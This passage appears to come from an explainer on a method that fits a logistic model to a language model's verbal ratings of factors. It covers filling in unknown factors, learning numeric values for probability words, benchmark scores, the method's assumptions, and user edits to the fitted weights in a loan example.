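A serious threat has a probability of σ(2) = 88%, and a joking one has a probability of σ(−0.5) = 38%. If a comment doesn't reveal whether the people are friends, the model fills in that factor 50 times and the method averages the resulting probabilities. If they are friends in 30 of the 50 completions, the probability is 0.6 × 38% + 0.4 × 88%, or 58%.

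The fit needs numbers, but the model has supplied only words, so He and colleagues estimate the value of each word together with the weights. They start from values published by psychologists and alternate between two steps. In the first, they average the word's current value with the logistic model's prediction, so "likely" at 0.70 and a prediction of 0.80 give 0.75 if both count equally. In the second, they refit the weights and the word values to these averages, keeping the words in order. Using fixed values instead lowered the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 6.8 points.

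With Qwen3-32B, the method scored 78.6% on average over five datasets, compared with 77.9% for GPT-5.2 and 68.1% for DeepSeek-R1. The method assumes that the factors cover everything relevant and that the model uses the words consistently. In a check of 7,680 pairs of combinations, the order of the words was consistent 87.6% of the time. Full coverage is harder to guarantee for comments, where sarcasm or a private reference can change the meaning in ways that no list of factors covers.

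A user can edit the fitted logistic model. In one loan example, setting the weight for credit history to zero raised the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. The edit doesn't change the language model, which would still use credit history if asked for a decision.
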